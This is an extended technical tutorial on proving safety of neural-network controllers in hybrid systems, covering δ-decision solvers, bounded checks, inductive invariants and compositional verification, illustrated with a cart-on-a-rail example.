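Proving a margin against disturbances requires adding a variable to the formula. Let the wind w be unknown but between −0.2 and 0.2, and let the flow be x' = u + w, with a new w for each flow. The formula for k jumps is then satisfiable if some starting point and sequence of winds carry the cart off the rail, so refuting it rules this out for every starting point and sequence. Holding the wind constant during each flow is enough, because the distance the cart covers depends only on the average wind, which lies within the same limits.

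With this wind, controller A runs off the rail after 19 jumps and controller B settles at 0.867, as it did in the weakened model. B withstands any steady wind up to 0.26, the difference between tanh(1) and 0.5. The numbers resemble those for δ = 0.01 because 0.02 per tenth of a second is a speed of 0.2. But a safe verdict for the model with wind is a guarantee about wind, in units an engineer can compare with a weather record, whereas the verdict for the original model with δ = 0.01 gives no such guarantee.

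### Should a δ-unsafe system count as unsafe?

Gao and colleagues argue that a controller should not be trusted if changing its model by a reasonable δ makes it unsafe, because physical systems cannot avoid slight perturbations. An exact analysis, they argue, would miss this problem. In their earlier paper they write that such a system "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice".

The borderline controller supports them, since nobody should run a cart whose safety depends on the seventh decimal place of an offset. The alarm for controller A at 18 jumps also points to a real weakness, because the cart later runs off the rail.

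The argument assumes, however, that the weakened model resembles the real machine under small disturbances. Gao and colleagues stress that δ is "purely syntactic", meaning that it changes the description of the system and not its trajectories directly. Two descriptions of the same system can therefore weaken differently. The same δ also applies to every condition, whatever its unit. With δ = 0.01, a drone model in metres and radians has a slack of one centimetre in position and more than half a degree in angle. In centimetres and degrees, the slack is a tenth of a millimetre and a hundredth of a degree.

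The unit chosen for the clock can change the verdict on controller B, even though the machine is the same. The calculation above left out the clock, which the automaton measures in seconds and resets every 0.1 seconds. In the weakened automaton the clock may start 0.01 off, drift by 0.01 during the flow and trigger the jump 0.01 early or late, so the time between readings can be anything from 0.07 to 0.13 seconds. Once B's cart has passed its normal resting point, the command pulls it back, but short intervals leave less time for this. Together with the slack in position and command, these short intervals can carry the weakened cart past 0.99 after about 60 jumps. dReach may then report controller B as δ-unsafe, although the exact cart never gets beyond 0.55. If the modeller measures the clock in milliseconds instead, the interval varies by at most 0.03 milliseconds and the weakened cart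 stays safe at every k.

The tolerance δ also distorts the verdict by accumulating. It enters at every flow and every jump, so its effect depends on how often the model jumps. If controller B reads the position every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.1, the real cart is, if anything, better controlled. But the weakened cart can now gain 0.02 every 0.01 seconds, equivalent to a wind of speed 2. B cannot hold against that, and the weakened cart leaves the safe interval in less than half a second. Encoding a network layer by layer would add more jumps at which δ enters.

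Some systems must also be fragile somewhere. *Approximated Symbolic Computations* (2013) notes that robust automata are not a natural model for multistable systems, which can settle into more than one state. For example, if a controller sends a cart to the nearer of two stations, then whatever network is used, there is a point between the stations where the smallest nudge decides where the cart goes. A δ-unsafe verdict from a start near that point may reflect the task rather than a fault in the controller.

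So the argument works when δ, in each condition, is about as large as a disturbance the machine will meet, and a single value of δ is seldom right for every condition. The sample trajectory that comes with a δ-unsafe verdict is more informative than the verdict alone. An engineer can replay it in the exact model, or work out what disturbance would produce it, and then ask a specific question about the machine, such as whether there will ever be a steady wind of 0.2 on this rail.

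### Trusting the solver

The discussion of safe verdicts so far assumes that dReal's "unsatisfiable" answers are correct. These answers are harder to check than δ-satisfiable ones, because only a δ-satisfiable answer comes with values that one can insert into the formula.

Gao and colleagues proved in their paper on satisfiability what conditions the interval method must meet to give correct answers. For "unsatisfiable" answers, the essential condition is that the solver never discards a point that satisfies the formula. A solver that discarded every box would report every controller as safe. The condition must hold for the computer's actual arithmetic and for the software that encloses the solutions of the differential equations, which in the 2014 version of dReach was an external library called CAPD.

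While building dReal, its developers found such an error in the standard C library on a then-current version of Ubuntu. When rounding upwards, the library returned a value above 10^53 for the sine of −2.437592. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) reports this bug and proposes that the solver record its run as a logical proof, which a separate, simpler program then checks.

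Each time the solver removes part of a box or splits it in two, a corresponding step is added to the proof, which concludes that the formula fails on the whole original box. The steps rest on basic facts, such as the claim that y = x and y = x² cannot both hold when x is between 1.7 and 2 and y is between 1 and 2. The checker verifies each fact with plain interval arithmetic. Here, y − x² lies between −3 and −0.89, so it cannot be zero. If the checker cannot verify a fact this way, it returns the fact to the solver for a more detailed proof.

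Gao and colleagues tried this on 916 inequalities from the Flyspeck project, a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. dReal found 107 of the formulas unsatisfiable within five minutes each, and the checker confirmed 72 of these. Checking can take far longer than solving. For one formula with six variables, dReal took under two seconds, while the checker took more than three minutes to check the two-million-line proof. According to the dReal project's page, the checker may never finish.

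These are arithmetical formulas with no differential equations, so they do not show that the method works for a closed loop with a plant. The basic facts still rest on numerical computation, though of a simpler kind. A proof covers only the formula that dReal received, so it would not reveal a mistake in dReach's translation of the automaton or in the network weights copied into the model.

*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), which proposes using dReal in control design, claims that an interactive theorem prover can easily check such proofs, but Gao and colleagues list an implementation of their checker in standard proof assistants as future work. Even a proof that passes the check depends on the numerical facts it starts from being correct. This is the main criticism Platzer and Qian make in *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025). They object that the earlier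 methods need separate axioms for each special function, and that users have to trust external algorithms to validate those axioms.

Platzer and Qian instead define a function by a differential equation with polynomial terms. Tanh, for example, is the solution of y' = 1 − y² that starts at 0. They prove that one finite list of axioms suffices for all functions of this kind. Their procedure replaces a function by a simpler approximation, proves within the same logic that the error is at most δ, and decides the resulting formula with a proof. Users would then no longer have to trust the C library. Platzer and Qian describe their results as theoretically motivated, and the length of the unrolled formula would still be a difficulty for a proof of this type about a learned controller in a closed loop.

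## When a bounded verdict already covers all future time

Checking the solver's proofs makes a safe verdict more trustworthy, but it does not lengthen the time the verdict covers. For the sampled cart, k = 46 covers 4.7 seconds whichever controller is used. Sometimes a verdict covering 4.7 seconds, or even a tenth of a second, is enough, because a short argument extends it to all later time. The premises of each such argument must be proved separately.

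### Operations that end

Suppose the cart makes a four-second trip, after which a brake locks its wheels. Controller A is good enough for this job because a safe verdict at k = 39 covers exactly 4.0 seconds, and the brake then holds the front cart at 0.966.

The argument holds only if every run ends within the bounds. A timer guarantees this for the cart, but a docking ends when the spacecraft touches the dock, which may take longer than planned. If some run takes 45 seconds, a 40-second check leaves out its last five seconds, which may be the most dangerous. The hazard must also end when the job does. For example, a landing model that stops at touchdown does not cover the roll along the runway.

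Time and jumps need separate limits. The bouncing ball makes infinitely many jumps in less than 4.3 seconds, so a time limit does not cap the jumps. A spacecraft that jumps between modes only three times can coast for any length of time after the last jump.

A solver can sometimes prove both limits itself. To show that no flow reaches length M, the user asks whether any of the flows 0 to K can last exactly M. If the answer is no, longer flows are also impossible, since they would have to pass through M. To show that no run makes more than K jumps, the user then asks whether a run can make K + 1 jumps, regardless of where it ends. The flow question comes first because an M that is too small cuts runs short, and a "no" to the second question would then prove nothing. As before, the edge of the region X has to count as unsafe, or runs that leave X will look like runs that have finished.

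### Returning to the starting set

Machines that run indefinitely need a different argument. Let I be a set of states and T a positive time. If every trajectory starting in I stays safe up to time T and is in I again at time T, then every trajectory starting in I stays safe forever.

The proof is by induction. A trajectory that starts in I is safe until time T and is in I at T. The rest of the trajectory therefore also starts in I, so it is safe for another T and is in I again at 2T. The same reasoning applies at every later multiple of T. Any future time t lies between nT and (n + 1)T for some whole number n, so the trajectory is safe at all future times.

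For controller B, the original starting interval from −0.1 to 0.1 does not work as I, because every cart that starts there drifts up towards 0.549 and never comes back. But a proof for a larger set also covers the original interval. Let I contain the positions from −0.1 to 0.8, just after a reading, with the matching command. One period (0.1 seconds) later, the cart that started at −0.1 is at −0.040 and the one that started at 0.8 is at 0.784. All the others are in between, since carts never overtake one another. Every cart is back in I and was safe on the way, so controller B is safe for ever, and the solver had to check only one jump.

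No choice of I works for controller A. Its command is at least 0.038 everywhere on the rail, so every cart moves up by at least 0.0038 after each reading. The carts nearest the top of any candidate set therefore leave it.

States that start in the set may also need several periods to return to it. For example, two quantities, p and v, might swap places at each reading and shrink by a tenth. If |p| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 0.5 at the start, then after one reading |p| ≤ 0.45 and |v| ≤ 0.9, which is outside the starting set. After two readings |p| ≤ 0.81 and |v| ≤ 0.405, which is inside. The argument works with T equal to two periods, provided that it is safe for |v| to reach 0.9 in between.

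Several details can break the proof:

- The state must include everything that affects the future. If the initial condition says u = 0 because the motor starts switched off, no cart returns to it. If the plant wears out, the wear is part of the state, and it does not go back.
- If the return time varies between trajectories, it needs a positive minimum. The ball that has just left the floor at 7 metres a second or less is always in that set again after the next bounce, but the flights last 1.43 seconds, then 0.71, and so on. Infinitely many returns add up to less than three seconds.
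- All trajectories must return. Under the one-neuron controller u = tanh(x), a cart that starts at exactly 0 stays there and so returns at every reading, while a cart that starts at 0.01 runs off the rail after about five seconds.

dReach looks for one run that reaches a target, so finding a run that returns to I at time T doesn't prove that every run does. To prove that, the user has to make "outside I at time T" the target and obtain a refutation.

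An enclosure of the reachable set is enough to prove the return, because if the enclosure at time T lies inside I, so does the exact set. For controller B, the enclosure's upper bound can be 0.016 too high and its lower bound 0.06 too low, and the enclosure will still be enough to prove the return. If an enclosure extends outside I, the system may really have left I, or the enclosure may just be loose.

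### Capture by a region that is already safe

An engineer may already have a proof that the system stays safe forever once it enters some region, perhaps because a simple conventional controller takes over there. The learned controller then has to keep the system safe only until every trajectory has entered that region.

This can fix controller A. Suppose the cart switches permanently from the network to the rule u = 0.5 − x at the first reading with x ≥ 0.5. A cart below 0.5 at one reading is below 0.534 at the next, so the switch always happens between 0.5 and 0.534. From then on, x changes to 0.9x + 0.05 between one reading and the next, which brings the cart closer to 0.5 without passing it. A cart between 0.5 and 0.534 therefore stays safe forever under the new rule.

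The slowest cart, which starts at −0.1, is at 0.494 after 1.0 second and at 0.528 after 1.1 seconds. Every cart has switched within 11 jumps, and controller A is safe for that long. A solver can prove that every cart has switched if the user asks it whether any run can still be in the network's mode after 11 jumps. The combined machine is safe for all time, even though the network alone would drive the cart off the rail.

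Both halves of the proof must assume the same dynamics. With a wind of up to 0.2 in either direction, the cart can leave the region from 0.5 to 0.534, but it cannot leave the region from 0.3 to 0.7. A proof that the cart stays in a region in still air therefore cannot complete a capture check that includes wind.

### Finite models and their largest useful depth

Bounded search can be a complete method when a system has finitely many states. If a run visits some state twice on the way to an unsafe state, cutting out the loop gives a shorter run to the same unsafe state. The shortest run to an unsafe state therefore visits no state twice, so with N states it has at most N − 1 jumps. Searching to that depth, called a completeness threshold, is enough to determine whether the system can ever reach an unsafe state.

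A finite abstraction can give a continuous system the same property. We can divide the rail into 200 cells of width 0.01 and add one state for everything beyond its ends. We then draw an arrow from one state to another if a cart in the first could be in the second at the next reading. Every real run follows the arrows, so if no path leads off the rail, the real cart is safe. With 201 states, it is enough to check paths of up to 200 jumps. For controller B, the search finds no new cell after 23 jumps, and the highest cell it reaches ends at 0.55.

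Without the abstraction, there is no finite set of states to count, because a cart under controller A never occupies the same position twice. A threshold also cannot depend only on the number of modes and variables. For any k, there is an offset slightly above tanh(1) for which the cart stays on the rail for k jumps and later runs off. This is because the position after k jumps varies smoothly with the offset and is below 1 when the offset is exactly tanh(1).

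Every system trivially has a threshold, which is the depth of the first failure if the system is unsafe and zero if it is safe. But no program can compute this threshold in general, even from the system's full description. For a fixed number of jumps, the formula for a stopwatch automaton contains only additions and comparisons, so a solver can decide it exactly. A program that computed thresholds would therefore let us decide reachability for these automata, which Henzinger and colleagues proved impossible.

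### Why raising k does not approach a proof

Getting "safe" at 50 jumps, then at 500, then at 4,000 does not necessarily bring a user closer to a proof of safety for all time. Suppose controller B's position sensor drifts, so that its reading falls short of the true position by a further 0.0001 each time. The cart settles as usual, but its true position then increases by 0.0001 per reading while its measured position stays where the controller is meant to hold it. The cart runs off the rail after about 4,500 readings, or seven and a half minutes. The verdict at 4,000 jumps is correct but gives no sign of this failure.

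Memory inside the controller can also cause behavior that a bounded check misses. An integrator, which adds up past errors, may grow for hours before it affects the command. If a controller counts its readings in a 16-bit register, the count returns to zero after 65,536 readings, or about an hour and 49 minutes at ten readings a second. A check with a smaller k doesn't cover what the software does at that moment.

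Errors in the enclosure accumulate, so the analysis often fails before the machine does. Take a pair of quantities that turns by 45 degrees in each control period and shrinks by a tenth. After 20 periods, the true set has about 12% of its original width. A tool that encloses the set in an axis-aligned box after every period has to widen the box by a factor of 1.27 each time, which makes it about 124 times its original width after 20 periods. Z. She's *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems* describes this wrapping effect as a problem for some interval-based methods. Shapes other than boxes reduce the error, but enclosures can still grow out of control, as CORA's did on the spacecraft benchmark.

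A long horizon can therefore be worse than a short one for proving lasting safety. In the return argument, the best T is usually the shortest one at which the reachable set is back inside the initial set.

### Searching for failure and for proof at once

Searching to greater and greater depths with an exact solver eventually finds an unsafe state if one is reachable, but it runs forever if the system is safe. Getting an answer in both cases requires a second procedure that eventually terminates on safe systems.

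No such procedure can work for every safe system, but Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, found one for linear and polynomial hybrid systems that fails only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* contains a similar result for several simple models, including linear hybrid automata. It defines a state as reachable under perturbation if the system can reach it with disturbances of size ε, however small ε is. It also proves that a program can always confirm in finite time that a state is not reachable in this sense. For robust systems, where tiny disturbances do not change which states are reachable, this definition agrees with ordinary reachability, so reachability is decidable.

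A margin helps the cell method because it can offset the error from replacing each position by its cell. That error moves the cart up by at most one cell width per reading, much like a wind. At x = 1, controller B pulls the cart back by 0.026 per reading. If the cells are narrower than that, no path of arrows crosses 1, wherever the cell boundaries fall. A program can therefore alternate between searching one jump deeper for a failure and trying a finer grid for a proof.

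| Offset of the controller | Exact cart | Search for a failure | Search for a proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (A) | runs off the rail | ends after 47 jumps | never ends |
| 0.7616 | runs off the rail | ends after about 245 jumps | never ends |
| tanh(1) (borderline) | approaches 1, never crosses | never ends | no cell width guarantees a proof |
| 0.76 | settles at 0.996 | never ends | ends at cell width 0.00016 or before |
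| 0.5 (B) | settles at 0.549 | never ends | ends at cell width 0.026 or before |

With an offset of 0.76, the rail needs about 12,500 cells, compared with about 80 for controller B. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells, so a small margin quickly makes the search impractical in problems with many variables.

Stefan Ratschan calls a method a quasi-decision procedure if it ends with a correct answer on every robust problem, though it may run forever on others. *Safety Verification of Non-linear Hybrid Systems Is Quasi-Semidecidable* (Ratschan, 2010) first proved a one-sided version, in which the method is sure to end only if the system is both robust and safe. *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (Ratschan, 2014) covered robust unsafe systems as well, in continuous time and for a very general class of hybrid systems. Neither result limits the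 number of jumps or the length of a run, so a "safe" answer covers all future time.

Ratschan argues, and repeats in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), that this is useful in practice because engineers usually design systems to be robust. That is less reassuring for a trained network, since ordinary training does not ensure a margin. The controller with offset 0.76 would look fine in every simulation. The user also cannot tell whether a search is slow or will never end, because nobody knows beforehand whether the system is robust.

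Gao and colleagues also object that the early results on robust systems do not translate directly into practical solvers and are sensitive to definitions. They cite earlier work in which the problems remain as hard as before under a slightly different notion of robustness and noise.

### Proofs of reaching and of never reaching

Two 2026 theorems from André Platzer's group in Karlsruhe are about proofs in differential dynamic logic, which works with the exact model. A logic is complete for a class of statements if every true statement in the class has a proof in that logic. The February theorem is about reaching a state, and the June theorem is about never reaching one.

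In February, Abou El Wafa and Platzer proved completeness for robust reachability, with no limit on the number of loop iterations or the length of flows. "From every permitted start, controller A can take the cart past 1" is a statement of this kind. To handle its unlimited loop, we show that finitely many rounds are enough. For each n, the set of starting points from which the cart can pass 1 within n jumps is open, which means that every point in it has some room around it within the set. These sets grow with n and together cover the whole starting interval. Since that interval is bounded and includes its end points, the set for a single n covers it, by compactness. For controller A this n is 49, the number of jumps the slowest cart needs.

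The theorem assumes that the statement has a robust form, in which targets and the tests along the way use strict inequalities and assumptions about the start use non-strict ones. This rules out exact tests such as s = 0.1, so the cart's clock would need a window such as 0.099 < s < 0.101. Variables that range over all values also need bounds.

The argument does not carry over to safety, because safety must hold for every n at once. Under the unstable controller u = tanh(x), the starting points from which the cart is still strictly inside the rail after n readings form an open interval around 0. This interval shrinks with every reading, and 0 is the only point that belongs to all of the intervals. Safety at 0 is therefore robust to small changes in the starting point up to any fixed depth, but not for all time.

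Abou El Wafa and Platzer also explain why no proof system can be complete for claims about every run of a loop. A loop that starts a counter at 0 and adds 1 any number of times can reach every whole number, so a claim about all its runs can express that an equation has no whole-number solution. By a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich, no program can list all the true claims of this type, as a complete proof system would. Their logic therefore forbids loops in claims about every run, and allows such claims only for flows with bounds on space and time. They leave a fuller treatment of safety to future work.

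This does not contradict Ratschan's result, which covers safety for all time. A counter of this sort works only if every addition is exact, because small errors in each round add up until the count is meaningless. Ratschan defines robustness under perturbations of the system itself, which excludes examples that depend on perfect counting, while strict inequalities in the statement do not exclude them.

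*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, June 2026) proves completeness for robust safety of a differential equation up to a fixed time T. The equation must be polynomial, and the initial and safe sets must be bounded and described by polynomial inequalities. Trajectories may start on the edge of the safe set but must be strictly inside it at every later moment up to T. An extension covers flows with a mode condition, as long as no starting point is stuck there.

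Suppose the safe set is x ≥ 0. An object that starts at rest at x = 0 and accelerates in the positive direction meets this requirement. A definition that requires safety under a small constant disturbance excludes it, because even the slightest push in the negative direction makes x negative at the start. The proof of the theorem treats the time just after the start separately from the rest. At first, the distance to the edge of the safe set may be tiny, but it grows at least as fast as some power of the elapsed time, and a precise enough polynomial approximation can establish this. Later, the distance has a positive minimum, so ordinary numerical approximation is enough.

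Safety proofs for loops must allow the system to start on the edge of the safe set. Platzer and Qian use a cart that must stay between −2 and 2 and whose controller acts at least every half second. It sets the speed to −1 if x ≥ 1 and to 1 if x ≤ −1, and otherwise picks any speed in between. A proof that one round keeps the cart in this range must let it start anywhere in the range, including at exactly −2. Theorems that require a gap between the initial and the unsafe states do not apply to this step. The new theorem guarantees that the step has a proof, and induction then covers any number of rounds. The user has to supply the range from −2 to 2 because the theorem does not provide a way to find a suitable set.

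Controller B is not polynomial, because it uses tanh, but a polynomial can approximate it. Between −0.1 and 0.8, p(x) = x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 differs from tanh(x) by less than 0.01, so a model that allows any command within 0.01 of 0.5 − p(x) includes every command the network can give there. These commands are all negative at x = 0.8 and all positive at x = −0.1, so the cart stays between −0.1 and 0.8 for any flow of up to 0.1 seconds. Once someone proposes this interval, the June theorem therefore guarantees a proof that controller B is safe for all future time. The proof also covers readings taken at irregular times, up to 0.1 seconds apart.

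## Extending bounded checks by inductive invariants

The interval from −0.1 to 0.8, which was used to prove controller B safe for all time, is called an inductive invariant. Given such a set, a few bounded queries about a single control period are enough to prove safety for all time.

### What the solver has to check

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps. A candidate set I proves safety if:

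- every initial state is in I
- every state that the system can reach in one step from I is also in I
- every state in I is safe

As with a return to the starting set, it follows by induction that the system is always safe.

A physical plant also moves between readings. If a weight on a spring swings exactly ten times a second, a controller that reads its position every 0.1 seconds always finds it in the same place. All three conditions can then hold at the readings even if the weight hits something on every swing. A sampled system therefore also needs the flow from every state in I to stay safe until the next reading.

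A solver can check each condition by searching for a state that violates it. Two of the searches involve no motion. One is for an initial state outside I, and the other is for an unsafe state in I. For the other two, the user gives dReach the candidate set in place of the initial set, with the clock at 0 and the command that matches each position, and sets k = 0, which allows one flow and no jumps. dReach then checks whether the cart can be outside I when the clock shows 0.1, and whether it can be unsafe at any moment of the flow. If the solver rules out all four violations, the loop is safe for any number of jumps. Gao and colleagues list the validation of invariants among the uses of a δ-complete solver and say that its answers carry similar guarantees there.

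For the carts, the obvious candidate for an inductive invariant is the whole rail, from −1 to 1. Carts never overtake one another, so it is enough to follow the carts that start at the two ends for one period.

| Controller | −1 moves to | 1 moves to | Is the whole rail inductive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.844 | 1.0038 | no |
| B | −0.874 | 0.974 | yes |
| Borderline | −0.848 | 1 | yes |

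The carts move in straight lines between readings, so they cannot leave the rail and come back within a period. Controller B is therefore safe forever from any start on the rail, not just the middle. Controller A fails the check. That alone does not show it is unsafe, because the check also includes starting points that no real run visits, but A's cart does reach the end of the rail.

### The tolerance in a one-step query

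A "δ-satisfiable" answer to one of these queries may be a false alarm, so the user can reduce δ or choose a different set and run the query again.

Reducing δ does not help when the candidate for controller B is the whole rail. The rail includes the position x = 1, which satisfies the loosened unsafe condition for every δ, so "δ-unsafe" is always a correct answer. The smaller interval from −0.9 to 0.9 avoids this problem because it stays 0.1 away from the unsafe region. A cart at 0.9 is at 0.878 one period later. With δ = 0.01, a cart that obeys the loosened constraints can still end the period outside the loosened interval, but with dReal's default of 0.001 it cannot, and "safe" is then the only correct answer to both flow queries. In general, δ must be small compared with the distance that the cart moves back into the set in one period.

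The inductive invariant method works when margins are thin. The cell method needed about 12,500 cells for the cart with offset 0.76. For the same cart, the interval from −0.9 to 0.998 is an inductive invariant, and δ = 0.00002 is small enough to confirm it.

The borderline controller's cart comes arbitrarily close to 1, so every inductive invariant for it contains states that satisfy the loosened unsafe condition. No choice of δ or invariant can therefore guarantee a "safe" answer, even though the exact reasoning in the table above proves this controller safe.

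### Safe sets that are not inductive

The rail worked as a candidate because the cart has no momentum. Suppose instead that a vehicle is at distance p from a wall and driving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most B = 8 metres per second every second. The controller picks a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The set of safe states, those with p ≥ 0, is not inductive for any controller. At 1 metre from the wall and 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels 1.96 metres before the next reading even under full braking, so it hits the wall.

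A useful invariant has to leave out the states from which a crash is unavoidable. A vehicle under full braking travels v²/(2B) before it stops, so the condition to add is

p ≥ v²/(2B), or equivalently 2Bp ≥ v².

At 20 metres per second, this condition requires a distance of 25 metres. Under full braking, p and v²/(2B) both fall at the rate v, so a vehicle that satisfies the condition continues to satisfy it until it stops. Teuber and colleagues use this condition in their cruise control proof, where p is the distance to the car in front and v is the difference in speed.

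A controller that does not always brake passes the one-step check if the stopping distance still fits after the next period. For an acceleration a held for T seconds, that means

p − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B).

With v = 20 and T = 0.1, the condition gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall (m) | What the controller may do |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | brake fully |
| 26 | brake at about 4 m/s² or more |
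| 27 | coast, or brake |
| 28 | accelerate at up to 3.9 m/s² |

Adding a condition in this way is called strengthening the invariant. The set gets smaller, so the proof must establish more about where each step ends, but it can also assume more about where the step starts.

A δ-tolerant solver has trouble with this set because full braking along its edge keeps the vehicle exactly on the edge. If the formula uses 7 instead of 8 while the brakes still deliver 8, the margin after one period at 20 metres per second is 0.28 metres. This margin shrinks to zero as the vehicle comes to rest.

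Strengthening can also be mechanical. Each time the one-step check fails, the user removes the states that leave the set and checks again. For controller A, the first round removes all positions above 0.996, and each later round removes another strip below the last. The 48th round removes 0.1, which is a permitted start, so controller A has no inductive invariant and is unsafe. On a safe system, the rounds may end with an inductive set or continue forever.

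### Assuming several safe steps in a row

n-step induction keeps the set as it is and relaxes the step condition instead. The literature calls it k-induction, but k already counts jumps here. It has two parts:

- base: every run from the initial set is safe at its first n readings
- step: every run that is safe at n consecutive readings, wherever it started, is also safe at the next one

The base case is an ordinary bounded check. With n = 1, the method is ordinary induction. As before, the motion between readings needs a separate check.

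If the controller always brakes fully and the vehicle's speed never exceeds 20 metres per second, the vehicle stops within 25 periods. A vehicle that has not passed the wall at 26 consecutive readings is therefore standing still at the last one, so it is also safe at the next. This means the condition p ≥ 0 passes the step check with n = 26, without a term for the braking distance. It fails with n = 25, because the vehicle could still be moving at 0.8 metres per second one centimetre from the wall. The step formula contains 26 copies of the controller, which makes it much harder to solve when the controller is a neural network, but only slightly harder when the controller always brakes.

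For controller A, with |x| ≤ 1 as the condition, the two checks come out as follows:

| n | Base | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 48 | holds | fails |
| 49 to 57 | fails | fails |
| 58 or more | fails | holds |

The step check fails up to n = 57 because for each of these n there is a position on the rail from which the cart is safe for exactly n readings. The longest such run starts at −1. From n = 58 on, no cart is safe for that many readings in a row, so the step check passes vacuously. But the base check fails from n = 49 on, because the cart that starts at 0.1 is past the end of the rail at 4.8 seconds, so no n passes both checks. A user who raises n from 1 stops at 49, with the same accident that the bounded search finds at 47 jumps.

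Raising n is not always enough to prove a safe system safe. Suppose the cart starts between −0.5 and −0.1 under the unstable controller u = tanh(x), and a soft buffer at the lower end leaves only x > 1 unsafe. The cart always moves away from the unsafe region. But for every n, a cart placed close enough above 0 would stay safe for n readings and then run off the end. The step check for x ≤ 1 therefore fails for every n, even though no real run reaches those positions. The stronger condition x ≤ 0 passes with n = 1.

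### Checking the network and the plant separately

A one-step query is short, but it contains the entire network and starts from the whole candidate set instead of a small initial set. Zhou and Tripakis found that such a query was too hard for a general solver. In their test system, a network with two hidden layers reads an object's position in a two-dimensional maze and chooses its horizontal and vertical movement. The object starts in a square of side 0.1, and the candidate invariant is a rectangle with 28 times the square's area. They gave the SMT solver Z3 one hour to check the step condition as a single formula, and compared this with a method that splits the condition in two.

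| Neurons per layer | Single formula (s) | Split condition (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 52 | 0.7 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.5 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 |
| 64 | over 3,600 | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.9 |

The split method first asks a network verifier for limits on the network's output and then asks Z3 whether the plant stays in the set for any output within those limits. Controller B shows why it has to cut up the set. Over the whole rail, B's commands lie between −0.262 and 1.262. If Z3 knows only this, it has to consider a cart at 1 with the command 1.262, which would leave the rail. The method therefore halves the interval wherever the check fails, and after three cuts it succeeds everywhere:

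| Position | Command | Position one period later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | 0.5 to 1.262 | −0.95 to 0.126 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.038 to 0.5 | 0.004 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.135 to 0.038 | 0.486 to 0.754 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.262 to −0.135 | 0.724 to 0.986 |

Zhou and Tripakis call such a list of positions and matching command limits a bridge. The method can also refute a candidate by finding a piece whose states all leave the set. With controller A, it finds one after halving the top piece ten times, because every cart between 0.998 and 1 is past 1 at the next reading.

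In the experiments, the method settled all 18 cases in under six seconds each, including nine in which noise reduced each movement by up to half. It proved 17 candidates inductive and refuted one, for a network with 128 neurons per layer. The refutation shows that the rectangle, which was the same for every network, is not an inductive invariant for this one. The network may still always keep the object in the safe region.

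Bounded tools were faster than the inductive proof. NNV, for example, followed the largest network for 50 steps in a few seconds. But the inductive proof also covers all later steps, and NNV and JuliaReach both failed on some of the mazes because their enclosures grew too loose.

It is unclear how well the method carries over to larger plants. Each cut halves a box along every dimension, so a box in the maze gives four pieces, while a box in twelve variables would give 4,096. The method also works only in discrete time. This is enough for the maze if the object moves in a straight line between steps, because it then cannot leave a rectangle and return. A plant with curved motion needs an added check between steps.

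### Controllers with random weights

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) applies the inductive method to controllers that are random by design. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, usually a bell curve, and draws new weights every time it computes a command. Because bell curves are unbounded, such a network can produce almost any command with some small probability, and over an unlimited run it will eventually produce a bad one.

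If controller B draws its offset at each reading from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, a series of high draws will eventually carry the cart off the rail. If the controller discards every draw more than 0.26 from the mean, the offset never exceeds tanh(1), and the whole rail is an inductive invariant whatever the remaining draws are.

Lechner and colleagues do the same for whole networks. They look for the largest ε such that the loop stays safe forever if every weight is within ε of its mean. The invariant is the set of states where a second, ordinary neural network g is at least zero. A solver searches for a state in the set that some choice of permitted weights leads out of, an initial state outside the set, or an unsafe state inside it. Any counterexamples are added to the training data for g, and the cycle repeats. The proof rests only on the final search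 finding no counterexamples, so it does not depend on how well g was trained.

The experiments covered three discrete-time systems with piecewise-linear dynamics. Each controller had two versions, one with random weights in every layer and one with the first layer's weights fixed. The table gives the largest ε, in standard deviations, that could be proved safe.

| System | First layer fixed | All layers random |
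| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable linear system | 2 (760 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 (40 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 (154 s) | 1.5 (225 s) |

Without retraining on the counterexamples, the search succeeded in only one of the six cases, and then only for 0.2 standard deviations. Both collision avoidance searches also failed without the simulated runs that labelled states as safe or unsafe before training.

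These proofs cover the trimmed network, not the original. A limit of two standard deviations keeps about 95% of the draws for any one weight, but a limit of 0.5 standard deviations keeps only 38%. Tighter limits therefore remove much of the real uncertainty that a user may have chosen a Bayesian network to represent.

### Moving a proof from an envelope to a network

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, deals with the physics in a proof that does not mention the network. It starts from a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the permitted commands for each state and leaves the choice among them open. The table of distances for the vehicle before the wall is part of one. The method then proceeds as follows:

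1. An engineer proves in differential dynamic logic that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe for ever. The proof uses an inductive invariant.
2. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted commands.
3. A network verifier checks that, in every state of the invariant, the network's command satisfies this formula.

Teuber and colleagues prove that the loop with the network is then also safe forever. The network check has no time variable and no differential equations, so the user only has to repeat step 3 after retraining. For the cart, the envelope permits any command u with −1 ≤ x + 0.1u ≤ 1. At x = 1 this requires u ≤ 0. Controller B's command there is −0.262, which meets the condition, but controller A's is 0.038, which violates it.

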